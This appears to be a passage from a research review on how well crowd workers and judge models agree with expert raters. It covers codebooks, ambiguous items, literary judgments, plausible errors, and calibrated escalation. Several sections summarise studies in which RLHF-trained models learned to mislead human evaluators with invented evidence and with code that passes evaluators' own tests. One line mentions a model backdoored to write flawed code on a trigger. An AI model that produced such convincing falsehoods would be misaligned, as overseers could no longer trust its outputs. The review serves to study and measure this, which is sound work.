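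The coders' agreement looks low partly because they had no training on the tasks, no practice round and no discussion of hard cases. A trained team would probably have done better. Rare labels also lower alpha. Of the 14 tasks, "commercial issues" had the third-highest raw agreement but the tenth-highest alpha, because nearly all the labels were "no". With 100 texts and few "yes" labels, one different label can change alpha a lot.

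The coders weren't specialists in most of these subjects either, so matching them isn't quite the same as matching experts. To check, Nakamura and colleagues asked five political scientists with doctorates to label the 20 texts in their own field that the crowd had labeled. Two worked on climate security and three on the World Bank's fiscal policy conditions.

| Agreement with the specialists | Texts that divided the models least | Texts that divided the models most |
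|---|---|---|
| Other specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral-student coders | 90% | 56% |
| Models | 90% | 56% |
| Crowd workers | 68% | 66% |

Each column has only ten texts per task, so the crowd's apparent lead on the hard texts means little. But the fall from 93% to 60% is large enough to take seriously, and shows that specialist knowledge doesn't settle every borderline case.

### Rewriting the codebook

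If loose instructions cause the disagreement, better ones should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tried better instructions on a task with a low alpha. Coders had to decide whether a passage from American foreign policy discussions during the Cold War concerned an adversary's domestic politics. One passage is about how the rebels differ among themselves and how American troops make it difficult to talk to them. It is partly about politics and partly about the military, so coders need instructions for passages that mix the two.

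The researchers wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, then they and the models labelled the same texts again. Alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

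The coders had already seen these texts and had written the new rules themselves, which could account for some of their improvement but not for the models'. The coders also disagreed with the original study's annotator no more than they did with one another under the new rules, so they hadn't just settled on a private convention.

The clearer codebook had a more limited effect on the crowd. Ten workers used the old codebook and twelve used the new one. Alpha among the workers rose from 0.05 to 0.36, but their raw agreement with the coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance. A developer who saw only the crowd labels would have seen that they became much more consistent, and might have assumed that agreement with experts rose just as much.

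So the low alpha on this task was partly due to the instructions. With the same topic, texts and coders, a second codebook closed more than half of the gap between the old alpha and perfect agreement. Without that second codebook, this disagreement would have looked like subjectivity. A forecast based on the topic alone would miss this, so a developer also needs to read the rules that raters will follow.

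One successful rewrite doesn't show that rewriting would help most subjective tasks as much. Nakamura and colleagues varied the prompts for seven open models on all 14 tasks and found that adding explicit classification rules raised agreement with the coders by only about 3 percentage points. Annotators also disagree considerably even when they use detailed codebooks written by specialists. The average alpha among the original annotators was 0.56 for a task on nostalgia in party politics and 0.45 for another published task with three categories. The best models came close to both figures.

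Rules can also raise agreement by changing what the labels measure. If a codebook counted a speech as emotive whenever it contained a word from a fixed list, a crowd worker, a model and a professor would all give the same label. But that label might have little to do with what the professor means by emotive.

### Items with more than one acceptable answer

Raters can give different labels even when they hold the same opinion. Suppose two moderators both think a comment is toxic on one reading and harmless on another, but they must answer "yes" or "no" when asked if it is toxic. If each picks at random, their labels will differ half the time.

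Guerdan and colleagues study what this does to the validation of judge models. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater gives one answer, from a response set, where the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. Let p be the share of raters who choose "no" when forced, and let β be the share of those raters who would also have accepted "yes". The share who find "yes" acceptable is then

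(1 − p) + βp

Suppose 60% of raters choose "no" when asked whether a comment is toxic, and β is the share of those raters who would also accept "toxic" as a label. If β is 0, 40% of all raters find "toxic" acceptable. If β is 0.5, 70% do. A website that hides any comment at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would leave the comment up in the first case and hide it in the second, even though the forced choices are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which answers each rater finds acceptable unless the form has an option for every combination, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both answers fit.

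The researchers tested eight judge models on 11 tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and summary fluency. The models answered in both formats, which let the researchers estimate β for each one. On fluency, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, so some judges were much more likely than others to call a text not fluent while still regarding "fluent" as acceptable.

On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked like the best judge under forced choices and Mistral Small the second worst. When Guerdan and colleagues used response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions to allow or block comments were 30% less consistent with human decisions. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge came first on both the standard agreement measure and a measure of practical performance.

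The human ratings came from existing datasets that contain only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume that β for people falls in the range they had found in models. Mistral Small's win therefore depends on an assumption about how people resolve such cases. The problem exists regardless of that assumption, but addressing it takes fairly little extra labelling. With about 100 items labelled in both formats, the researchers could choose judges almost as well as if they had known exactly how to translate between the formats.

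This means a task can have low agreement for a reason unrelated to the quality of its cheap labels. A judge model could accept the same answers as an expert and still get a poor kappa because it breaks ties differently. This also qualifies the codebook result, since a rule for mixed cases improves agreement partly by specifying how to break ties.

### Trained writers and general readers

One would expect taste to dominate judgments of literary quality most of all. If it did, professional writers should disagree with each other about as much as other readers do.

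Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, found a different pattern. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and several language models composed passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Both groups of readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In some comparisons the AI passage came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, working from instructions and sample passages. In others it came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the complete works of the author in question. (The shares for prompted models below follow from the published odds ratios.)

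| Judgments of writing quality | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa within the group, prompted models | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Share who chose the AI passage, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Kappa within the group, fine-tuned models | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Share who chose the AI passage, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |

When the AI passages came from prompted models, the writers agreed moderately with one another and mostly chose the human passage, while general readers tended to prefer the model's. We would expect this pattern if writers share professional standards. The writers agreed even more about which passage better captured the author's style, with a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.10 for general readers.

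The general readers' labels contained some signal despite their low kappa. Each pair in this condition had 19 general readers, and if a kappa of 0.08 roughly measures one reader's reliability, the average of 19 has a reliability of about 0.62. As a group, they had a weak but real preference for the AI prose. The students who rated poems also differed from the poets as a group, and they gave higher scores, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09.

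Fine-tuning brought the two groups' overall preferences together. Both now favoured the AI passages, and the writers agreed with one another even more than before. The task was as subjective as before but the passages had changed, so a description of the task alone could not have predicted both results.

It is unclear what standard the writers shared. With prompted models, they were much less likely to choose a passage that an AI detector scored as machine-written, and clichés explained some of that effect. General readers' choices varied much less with the detector's score. Fine-tuning removed most of the detectable style. So the writers may have agreed partly because they had all learned to dislike the same chatbot habits. They had also written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own work, they may have recognised conventions from their training in each other's work.

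Experts don't agree this well on every question about fiction. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of human agreement on many kinds of writing, and lists a kappa of only 0.27 for experts who applied a set of craft tests to 48 stories. Choosing the better of two passages may be easier than deciding whether a story passes a particular test, or the tests may leave more room for interpretation. The studies differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

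*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) analyses 101 annotators from five datasets and finds two main types of reader, which only partly match the division between experts and lay readers. One type, largely lay readers, gives more weight to features such as sentence complexity, readability and varied vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, judges more holistically. Kaufman and colleagues describe an older study of children's collages that suggests a gradient of expertise. Artists' ratings of creativity correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' and at 0.44 with psychologists'. The study used only 22 collages, but this order is what one would expect if people learn a standard through training and practice.

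### What low expert agreement predicts

Low agreement among experts predicts that a cheap rater will score poorly against any single expert, because expert disagreement limits how well any rater can score. For peer review, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* gives an average kappa of 0.17 between reviewers across 48 studies. Expert ratings of argument quality had an alpha of at most 0.22. A developer therefore learns almost nothing about a judge model from a score of 0.2 on either task.

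Even when agreement is low, a cheap label may be as good as one from another expert. On Nakamura and colleagues' less reliable tasks, the models agreed with the coders at least as well as the coders agreed with one another. Combining labels helped here too, since alpha was about 0.08 higher when the models were compared with the majority vote of the three coders than with individual coders. If disagreement comes from taste, a developer may also prefer the average of many cheap labels to one expert's opinion, provided the two groups have similar tastes.

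High expert agreement is a weaker guide, because professional standards can produce it on tasks where outsiders do badly. Models can fail on such tasks too. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, compared four models with human annotators on 2,000 Reddit comments and 28 emotion labels. They used a measure of the distance between two sets of labels that is 0 when the sets have identical proportions and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance grew as the annotators disagreed more, as the subjectivity view predicts. But it was already 0.31 to 0.56 on comments where every annotator had chosen the same emotion. A small model trained on labels from the same dataset got it down to 0.10, so the annotators' shared understanding was learnable, even though a general-purpose model didn't have it. (Something similar happens with warnings from code-checking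 tools, where people agree and models don't.)

Many projects have only one expert, so they can't measure expert agreement. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied the annotation of evaluative language in TED talks, which they call a highly subjective task. Their 24 linguistics students, most of whom weren't working in their native language, didn't agree well. Models came closest to a trained linguist's labels, and the best one reached an F1 of 0.77 after fine-tuning. This is encouraging for replacing student annotators with models, but it doesn't show whether the best model learned a standard that linguists share or the habits of one linguist.

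Expert agreement can't serve as a forecast, and features of the text itself look like weak substitutes so far. Nakamura and colleagues tried six, including rare vocabulary, hedging and negation, and only length was significantly related to disagreement among the coders. They suspect that ambiguity depends on how a passage fits a particular rule, for example whether a politician's routine thanks to a colleague count as emotive rhetoric. Inoshita and colleagues had more success with a score for how plainly people name an emotion. Across the 28 emotions, the score correlated at 0.51 with agreement between models and annotators; that agreement was high for gratitude and low for approval. But they calculated the score from comments that people had already labelled, so it would need a new test before it could count as a forecast.

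Disagreement among different models is more promising, because it needs no human labels and picked out texts that divided the specialists. Asking a single model the same question repeatedly works less well. Nakamura and colleagues ran each of seven open models ten times, and only three changed their answers significantly more often on texts that divided the coders. Inoshita and colleagues found that one model's uncertainty correlated with human uncertainty at only 0.20 to 0.24. Even a varied panel would miss any bias that its models share, such as general readers' taste in prose.

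## The view that plausible errors decide agreement

The plausible-error view holds that cheap labels depart from expert judgment when outputs contain mistakes that a non-expert would probably accept as correct. It starts from several of the experiments so far, in which agreement changed although the task stayed the same. A judge model caught most of the wrong maths answers from a weak model but few from a strong one, and general readers and trained writers came to prefer the same passages after fine-tuning changed the AI prose. Any rater will catch a travel chatbot's claim that Lisbon is in Norway, but most will accept its claim that a passport needs three months' validity when the country requires six. Whether cheap labels are safe to use for a task can therefore depend on the outputs.

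### The arithmetic of missed errors

Suppose experts would find a flaw in a share p of the outputs. The cheap rater catches a share d of the flawed outputs and wrongly rejects a share f of the sound ones. The rater then disagrees with the experts on the flawed outputs it misses, p(1 − d), and on the sound outputs it rejects, (1 − p)f, so

agreement = 1 − p(1 − d) − (1 − p)f

With f fixed at 0.05, the formula gives these results:

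| Outputs with flaws (p) | Flaws caught (d) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 93.5% | 0.68 |
| 40% | 80% | 89% | 0.77 |
| 10% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.18 |
| 40% | 20% | 65% | 0.17 |

When the rater catches only a fifth of the flaws, raw agreement depends heavily on how common flaws are, while kappa barely changes. Kappa depends mostly on what share of the flaws the rater catches, and so on how plausible the flaws are.

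This is a problem for pilots that use easy outputs. A developer who tries the lenient rater on 100 outputs, 10 of them flawed, should find agreement of about 87.5%, while a rater who accepted everything would score 90%. On harder questions, where the system gets 40% wrong, the same lenient rater agrees with the experts only 65% of the time. Kappa would have been low in the pilot, but the estimate would have been imprecise because only ten outputs tested whether the rater can catch flaws. A rater who catches two out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. It would help to include more flawed outputs in the pilot and to report d and f separately, so that the developer can calculate agreement for a different p.

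As flawed outputs become more common, agreement falls only if the rater misses flawed outputs more often than it rejects sound ones. For example, a strict rater who catches 95% of flaws but rejects 30% of sound outputs agrees with experts on 72.5% of outputs when 10% are flawed and on 80% when 40% are. The judge model in *Beyond Case Law* was strict in this way, so plausible errors can explain less than a tenth of its disagreement with the human raters.

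### Ordinary and misleading answers

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a test called LLMBar that keeps the kind of task fixed and varies how misleading the worse answer is. Each of its 419 items has an instruction and two answers, only one of which follows the instruction. The researchers took the 100 natural pairs from existing collections of human preferences, and dropped or edited pairs in which neither answer was objectively better. For the 319 adversarial pairs, they wanted the worse answer to look better.

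The researchers often got an attractive wrong answer by using a good answer to a different request. They searched for an instruction similar to the original, then paired a weak model's answer to the original with a stronger writer's answer to the similar one. For example, a request to shorten a recipe might come with a polished recipe for another dish. GPT-4 wrote some of the similar instructions and some attractive but wrong answers, and the researchers wrote 46 pairs by hand. They also had four ChatGPT-based judges compare candidate pairs in both orders, and discarded a pair if most of the eight verdicts were right.

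Experts agreed on 94% of the finished items. GPT-4, with a plain prompt, chose the right answer in 93.5% of natural pairs and 73.1% of adversarial ones. Adding general rules to the prompt, such as one to prioritize following the instruction, raised the adversarial score to 80.8%.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, later ran six other models on both sets:

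| Judge model | Kappa, natural pairs | Kappa, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Command R+ | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, so the natural pairs were enough to identify the best judge. But they did not reliably predict how well a judge would handle misleading answers. Gemini 1.5's kappa was only 0.05 below GPT-4o's on the natural pairs but 0.29 below on the adversarial ones. If the right answer came first half the time, Mixtral 8x7B's kappas correspond to 77% accuracy on the natural pairs and 53% on the adversarial ones, which is barely better than guessing.

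The way Zeng and colleagues filtered the pairs probably exaggerates the drop. They kept pairs that ChatGPT-based judges tended to get wrong, which partly explains why ChatGPT scored worse than chance. Any model with similar biases will also do badly. The instructions in the two sets also came partly from different collections. The researchers decided how many misleading pairs to include, so LLMBar can't show how often such pairs occur in ordinary use.

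Small judge models still often choose wrongly on the adversarial pairs. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After ordinary training on examples of judging, they chose correctly 56% and 55% of the time. Further training on user votes from Chatbot Arena raised this only to 60% and 57%. The paper's method estimates how reliable each verdict is from the model's internal activations, and puts the most weight on correcting wrong verdicts that look unreliable. With this method, the models reached 65% and 70%, still below GPT-4's 2023 score with a plain prompt.

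Even a much stronger model can do well on one part of a test and badly on another. *VERA* has no LLMBar results for models of that size, but *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) includes a task on which GPT-5.5 classified accuracy correctly 97.1% of the time overall. It scored 99.7% on one subset and 63.1% on another, which contained 52 of its 53 errors. GPT-OSS-120B scored 96.8% and 83.0% on the same subsets, so a developer who tested both models only on the first subset would have chosen the one that did worse on the second. The subsets may differ in more than how plausible the errors are, so this is weaker evidence for the view than the LLMBar results are.

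### Lay trust in inaccurate medical advice

LLMBar's misleading answers are artificial, but Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used mistakes that a model had made on its own. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated each AI answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

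They picked 30 AI answers from each class and 30 of the doctors' answers. In one of their experiments, 96 online participants each read ten questions with one answer apiece, without knowing who had written it. They said whether the answer was valid and rated it on scales from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
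| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

If we treat the physicians' classes as the expert labels, the lay participants caught 13% of the flawed AI answers and wrongly rejected 5% of the sound ones. With 44% of answers flawed, they would agree with the physicians on about 59% of AI answers, for a kappa of 0.09. If a better model gave flawed answers only 5% of the time and laypeople judged each kind of answer as before, agreement would rise to 91%, but kappa would still be only 0.08. Agreement would rise because the model made fewer mistakes, even though laypeople were no better at finding them.

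The participants rejected doctors' answers (19%) more often than inaccurate AI answers (13%), though that difference may be due to chance. They said the doctors' answers were harder to understand, which could explain some of the rejections. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time.

The physicians' labels are a weaker standard than they seem. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have been incomplete or debatable instead of wrong. The physicians may also have marked AI answers down because they knew the source. Three of the four later rated the doctors' answers too, and scored the AI answers significantly lower on accuracy. Six other physicians, who didn't know who wrote each answer, found no significant difference.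 The first group may therefore have rated the AI answers too harshly, which would make laypeople's trust look more misplaced than it was. The study also used GPT-3, which is now very old, and its participants only imagined themselves as patients.

### Training on approval

Training can change which errors a system makes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, fit a reward model that predicts those ratings, and adjust the original model to earn higher predicted ratings. The model loses reward only for errors that the raters notice.

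Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, 20 with obvious errors and 20 with plausible ones. Raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the plausible ones, and they wrongly reject 5% of the correct answers. Overall, they catch half of the wrong answers and agree with experts on 77% of all answers, with a kappa of 0.48.

Training then removes 18 of the 20 obvious errors and none of the plausible ones. The raters catch only 17% of the 22 wrong answers that remain, and kappa falls to 0.16, though raw agreement hardly changes, at 78%. The raters now reject about 8 answers in 100 instead of 23, so the developer sees a big improvement. The system has improved, but nearly all its remaining errors are the kind the raters usually accept. This can happen without the model learning to mislead anyone.

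*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a worse outcome, in which the errors became more convincing. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers used 250 questions to compare each model before and after training.

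Thirty-five native English speakers judged the reading answers, with three minutes and access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers checked the verdicts against known right answers for reading and full sets of tests for programming, not against expert opinion. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they lacked enough human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

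| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Correct verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 57.1% → 41.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 59.2% → 51.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 68.7% → 54.3% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after it was trained, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In one reading condition, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than right. They used the full three minutes on answers in the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't putting in less effort.

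The comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The original's evidence was sometimes nonsensical and its arguments often contradicted themselves, while the trained version wrote consistent arguments with convincing fake quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied more on their own three to five tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

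Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the experiment produced much of the effect. They found that the code for the reading task gave the model only the start of each passage during training. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by sounding persuasive.

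They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model that saw the full passage and reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the shortened passages can't be the whole explanation, though the result seems to depend heavily on the set-up. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's group replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human raters also work with limited information. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model sees, but it is less convincing for the model in training, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

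The challenge does not refute the human measurements. Wen's evaluators did accept more wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems too. They also accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. It is still unclear how often ordinary training makes errors more convincing.

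The answer matters because evaluators can become much worse at catching errors and still accept fewer of them, if training makes errors rare enough. A rough combination of the two studies illustrates this. Suppose training cuts the share of wrong answers from 51% to 28%, as in the repeat, while the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as Wen and colleagues measured. Accepted errors then fall from about 24% to 20% of all outputs.

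A forecast of agreement made before training can fail whether it is based on d or on the task description. A developer who measures d on the old outputs learns how well raters catch errors that training may remove. The task description doesn't change with training, so a forecast based on it would give the same figure before and after. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, however, the evaluators were right on 68.7% of programs before training and 54.3% after it.

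### Estimating plausible errors without expert labels

To count plausible errors, a developer must know which outputs are wrong and which of those the cheap rater accepts. That seems to require the expert labels the forecast was supposed to replace. The formula is also true by definition, because on a right-or-wrong task a rater can disagree with experts only by accepting flawed outputs or rejecting sound ones. A developer can't use it to forecast agreement without estimating p, d and f from other evidence.

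One way to estimate d is to plant errors. The developer has someone who knows the subject insert mistakes into outputs known to be sound, then counts how many the cheap raters catch. Ospanov and colleagues tested judge models this way on Olympiad proofs. Planting errors can't estimate p, because the developer decides how many to insert, and it estimates d well only if raters catch planted errors about as often as natural ones.

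Plausible mistakes are hard to make on purpose. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were wrong or unhelpful, most were either correct or obviously wrong, and LLMBar includes only 47 pairs built this way. Newer models may be better at this, but a developer who plants errors that are too obvious will overestimate d.

Wen and colleagues found a similar gap for an automatic detector. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code in response to a trigger. A classifier that reads the model's internal activations scored 99.3% at detecting the flawed programs, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A similar classifier did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own trained model. This evidence comes from a classifier rather than crowd workers, but a developer who relies on planted errors makes the same assumption,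 that a rater who catches deliberate flaws will also catch the ones that arise in training.

A developer learns more from planted errors when crowd workers miss them, because workers who miss errors cruder than the system's own will probably miss the system's errors too. Workers who catch the crude errors may still miss subtler ones.

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of artificial errors, because the system makes its own mistakes on them. A developer could have it answer a few hundred exam questions, ask the cheap raters to judge the answers without the key, and then use the key to calculate p, d and f. Those values are hard to extend to requests that have no key, because such requests may produce other kinds of error, and often neither of two answers is clearly better. Zeng and colleagues reached 94% agreement among experts partly by removing pairs with no clearly better answer.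 They cite 66% and 63% agreement between annotators on two earlier datasets.

Questions with known answers are better suited to detecting change. The developer could keep a set of exam questions out of training, ask the system those questions after each training round, and have the same kind of raters judge the answers. If the raters start accepting more of the wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators did, older measurements of agreement are out of date. This only requires that d tend to move in the same direction on the exam questions as on the real task, even if its values differ.

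With d and f from such a set, the developer can also estimate p on the real task from the share of outputs that the cheap raters reject. Call that share q. Since q = pd + (1 − p)f,

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the lenient rater (d = 0.2, f = 0.05) rejects 11% of outputs, the estimate for p, the share of outputs that are flawed, is 40%. With the same rejection rate, the estimate would be 60% if d were 0.15 and 24% if d were 0.3. As errors become more plausible, d gets closer to f and the estimate becomes less reliable.

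Raters' confidence isn't a good guide to their errors either. After the model was trained on the reading task, Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers with complete confidence. Xu and colleagues found that the confidence Qwen3 models expressed did little to separate their right verdicts from their wrong ones. The score based on internal activations did better, but computing it requires a set of verified verdicts.

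A developer can sometimes spot a problem from the outputs alone, without any labels. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code for the reading task, their trained models picked the same option, always A or always B, in about 98% of answers. A model answering from the passage would do that only if nearly all the right answers were in the same position. A developer who noticed this could have guessed that p was close to a half, but would still have needed raters to judge the arguments to find out how many of the errors they would accept.

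## The view that agreement must be measured, not inferred from task features

A developer who knows all the evidence about the five features may still not be able to predict agreement on a new task. Missing knowledge, vague instructions and plausible errors all lower agreement in some experiments, but how much depends on the judge model, its prompt and the system that wrote the outputs. On the measurement view, the developer should therefore measure agreement on the task itself instead of guessing from its description. Bavaresco and colleagues' advice to validate judge models on each task reflects the same view.

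The cheaper way to do this uses only the cheap labels, for instance by checking whether several judge models agree with each other or how confident they are. The other way is to pay experts to label a small sample and measure agreement directly. This doesn't predict agreement in advance, but it can still cost far less than having experts label everything.

### Agreement among models on ten software tasks

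*Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models agree with people on the tasks where the models agree with one another. It took ten annotation tasks from five earlier datasets and gave six models the human raters' instructions, usually with three worked examples. The raters had judged summaries of code on four criteria and compared pairs of functions on three. They had also checked whether variable names fitted their values, looked for causal statements in software requirements, and decided whether a code change had dealt with a warning from a static analysis tool, which looks for errors in code without running it.

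These are average Krippendorff's alphas. The figures for models cover the three strongest of the time, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Task | Among people | Between models and people | Among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions: same goals | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Functions: same operations | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Functions: same effects | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Variable names | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
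| Summaries: accuracy | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Summaries: similarity | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Summaries: adequacy | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Causal statements | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Summaries: conciseness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Static analysis warnings | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Agreement among the models correlated with agreement between models and people (Spearman coefficient 0.65). Ahmed and colleagues suggest replacing one human rating per item with a model's if the models' alpha with one another is above 0.5. If it is lower, they suggest using a model in place of a person only on the items where the model is most confident.

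Eight tasks passed the threshold of 0.5. On seven of them, GPT-4 could replace one rating per item without significantly changing the raters' overall agreement. On the eighth, the similarity of summaries, it could do so for only half the items. The threshold worked well on these tasks, but Ahmed and colleagues chose it after seeing the results and acknowledge that it may not suit other tasks.

Static analysis warnings give the strongest support for the method. The two human raters agreed at 0.80, and judging by that, one would expect the models to do well. But the models' agreement with the humans was only 0.15. Their alpha with one another was also low, at 0.12, so a developer could have seen the problem before collecting any human labels.

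Conciseness is the worst case. The models agreed with each other at 0.74 on which summaries were concise but agreed with people at only 0.21. Ahmed and colleagues point out that people hardly agreed with each other either (0.24), which is also why replacing a human rating did no visible harm. But noisy human ratings may not fully explain the low agreement. If we treat the alphas as reliabilities, which is very rough, agreement between models and people could have reached √(0.24 × 0.74) = 0.42. The models may have shared an idea of conciseness that differed from the raters'.

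Ten tasks are too few to show which signal predicts best. In the table below, only the 0.65 comes from Ahmed and colleagues. The other figures are arithmetic from their published averages, and they show how well each signal predicts agreement between models and people when one task is left out:

| Signal | All ten tasks | Without static analysis warnings | Without conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among models | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
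| Agreement among people | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

Agreement among models looks like the better predictor across all ten tasks, but agreement among people looks much better if static analysis warnings are excluded. There is no good reason to exclude that task, since developers will meet others like it, but a conclusion that depends on a single task is weak. A rough 95% interval for the 0.65 runs from about 0 to 0.9. This interval is too narrow because it assumes the ten tasks are independent, and seven of them come from two datasets.

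Low agreement among models is still more informative than high agreement, for a reason that doesn't depend on this sample. When two models give an item different labels, at most one of them can match the expert. If they differ on 40% of items, their average raw agreement with the expert can't exceed 80%. But if they agree on every item, they could both be right every time or wrong every time. (Disagreement between models also picked out the political texts that divided Nakamura and colleagues' specialists.)

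### Trusting a judge only when it is confident

A judge model that does badly on a task overall may still do well on some items. Ahmed and colleagues looked for such items using the probability that GPT-4 assigned to its own answer. GPT-4 could replace one human rating without a significant change in agreement on the 60% of causal statements and the 50% of static analysis warnings where it was most confident. This test is lenient, since each warning had two ratings and replacing one of them on half the warnings changes only a quarter of the ratings. GPT-4 also sometimes disagreed with the human majority on the 10% of items where it was most confident.

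Choosing the cut-off is the hard part, because models tend to be overconfident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found that GPT-4-turbo matched people's preferences between chatbot answers 72% of the time, but its stated probabilities were wrong by about 22 percentage points on average. They then simulated five annotators by having the model judge each item five times, each time after seeing a different annotator's past choices, and used the average probability as its confidence. This cut the error to about 10 points and raised the chance that a right verdict would get a higher confidence than a wrong one from 64% to 72%, which is still far too low for a cut-off to separate right verdicts cleanly from wrong ones.

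Jung and colleagues then set the cut-off using human labels. A user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The procedure starts with only the most confident verdicts and gradually lowers the cut-off. At each step, it uses the labelled sample to calculate a plausible upper limit on the true disagreement rate, and it stops before that limit exceeds 10%. If 200 labelled items are above the cut-off, the judge may disagree with the human majority on no more than 14 of them, or 7%. The 3-point margin allows for the chance that disagreement is lower in the sample than it is overall.

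The full method first shows each item to a cheap model and passes it to a stronger one if the cheap model isn't confident enough. Jung and colleagues tried it on pairs of summaries with 500 human-labelled items for setting the cut-offs, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Items labelled by a model | Tests that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo labels everything | 100% | 0% |
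| GPT-4-turbo labels items when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, with a cut-off that just met the target on the human-labelled items | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Jung and colleagues' method | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method also used human labels, but without a safety margin it missed the target more than half the time. The full method met its guarantee but left 44% of items for people to label.

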